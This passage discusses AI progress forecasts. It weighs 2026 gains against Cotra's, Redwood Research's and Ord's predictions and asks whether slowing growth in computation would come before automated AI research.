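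Progress in 2026 also shows little sign of slowing. Cotra's forecast for the whole year looked too low after two months, and Redwood dropped its prediction that 2026 would be slower than 2025. This evidence doesn't refute Ord's forecast, which starts in 2027. The fast gains have also been in software, where computers can check much of the work, and Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly with such tasks.

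Growth in computation might also slow too late to prevent automated research. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated that AI systems would complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability after about four years. It suggested that automation might speed up AI research substantially at that point, and predicted that growth in computation would start slowing at around the same time. The length of tasks AI systems can complete has since grown faster than the 170-day doubling time used in that forecast, which makes it more likely that automation will come before the slowdown.
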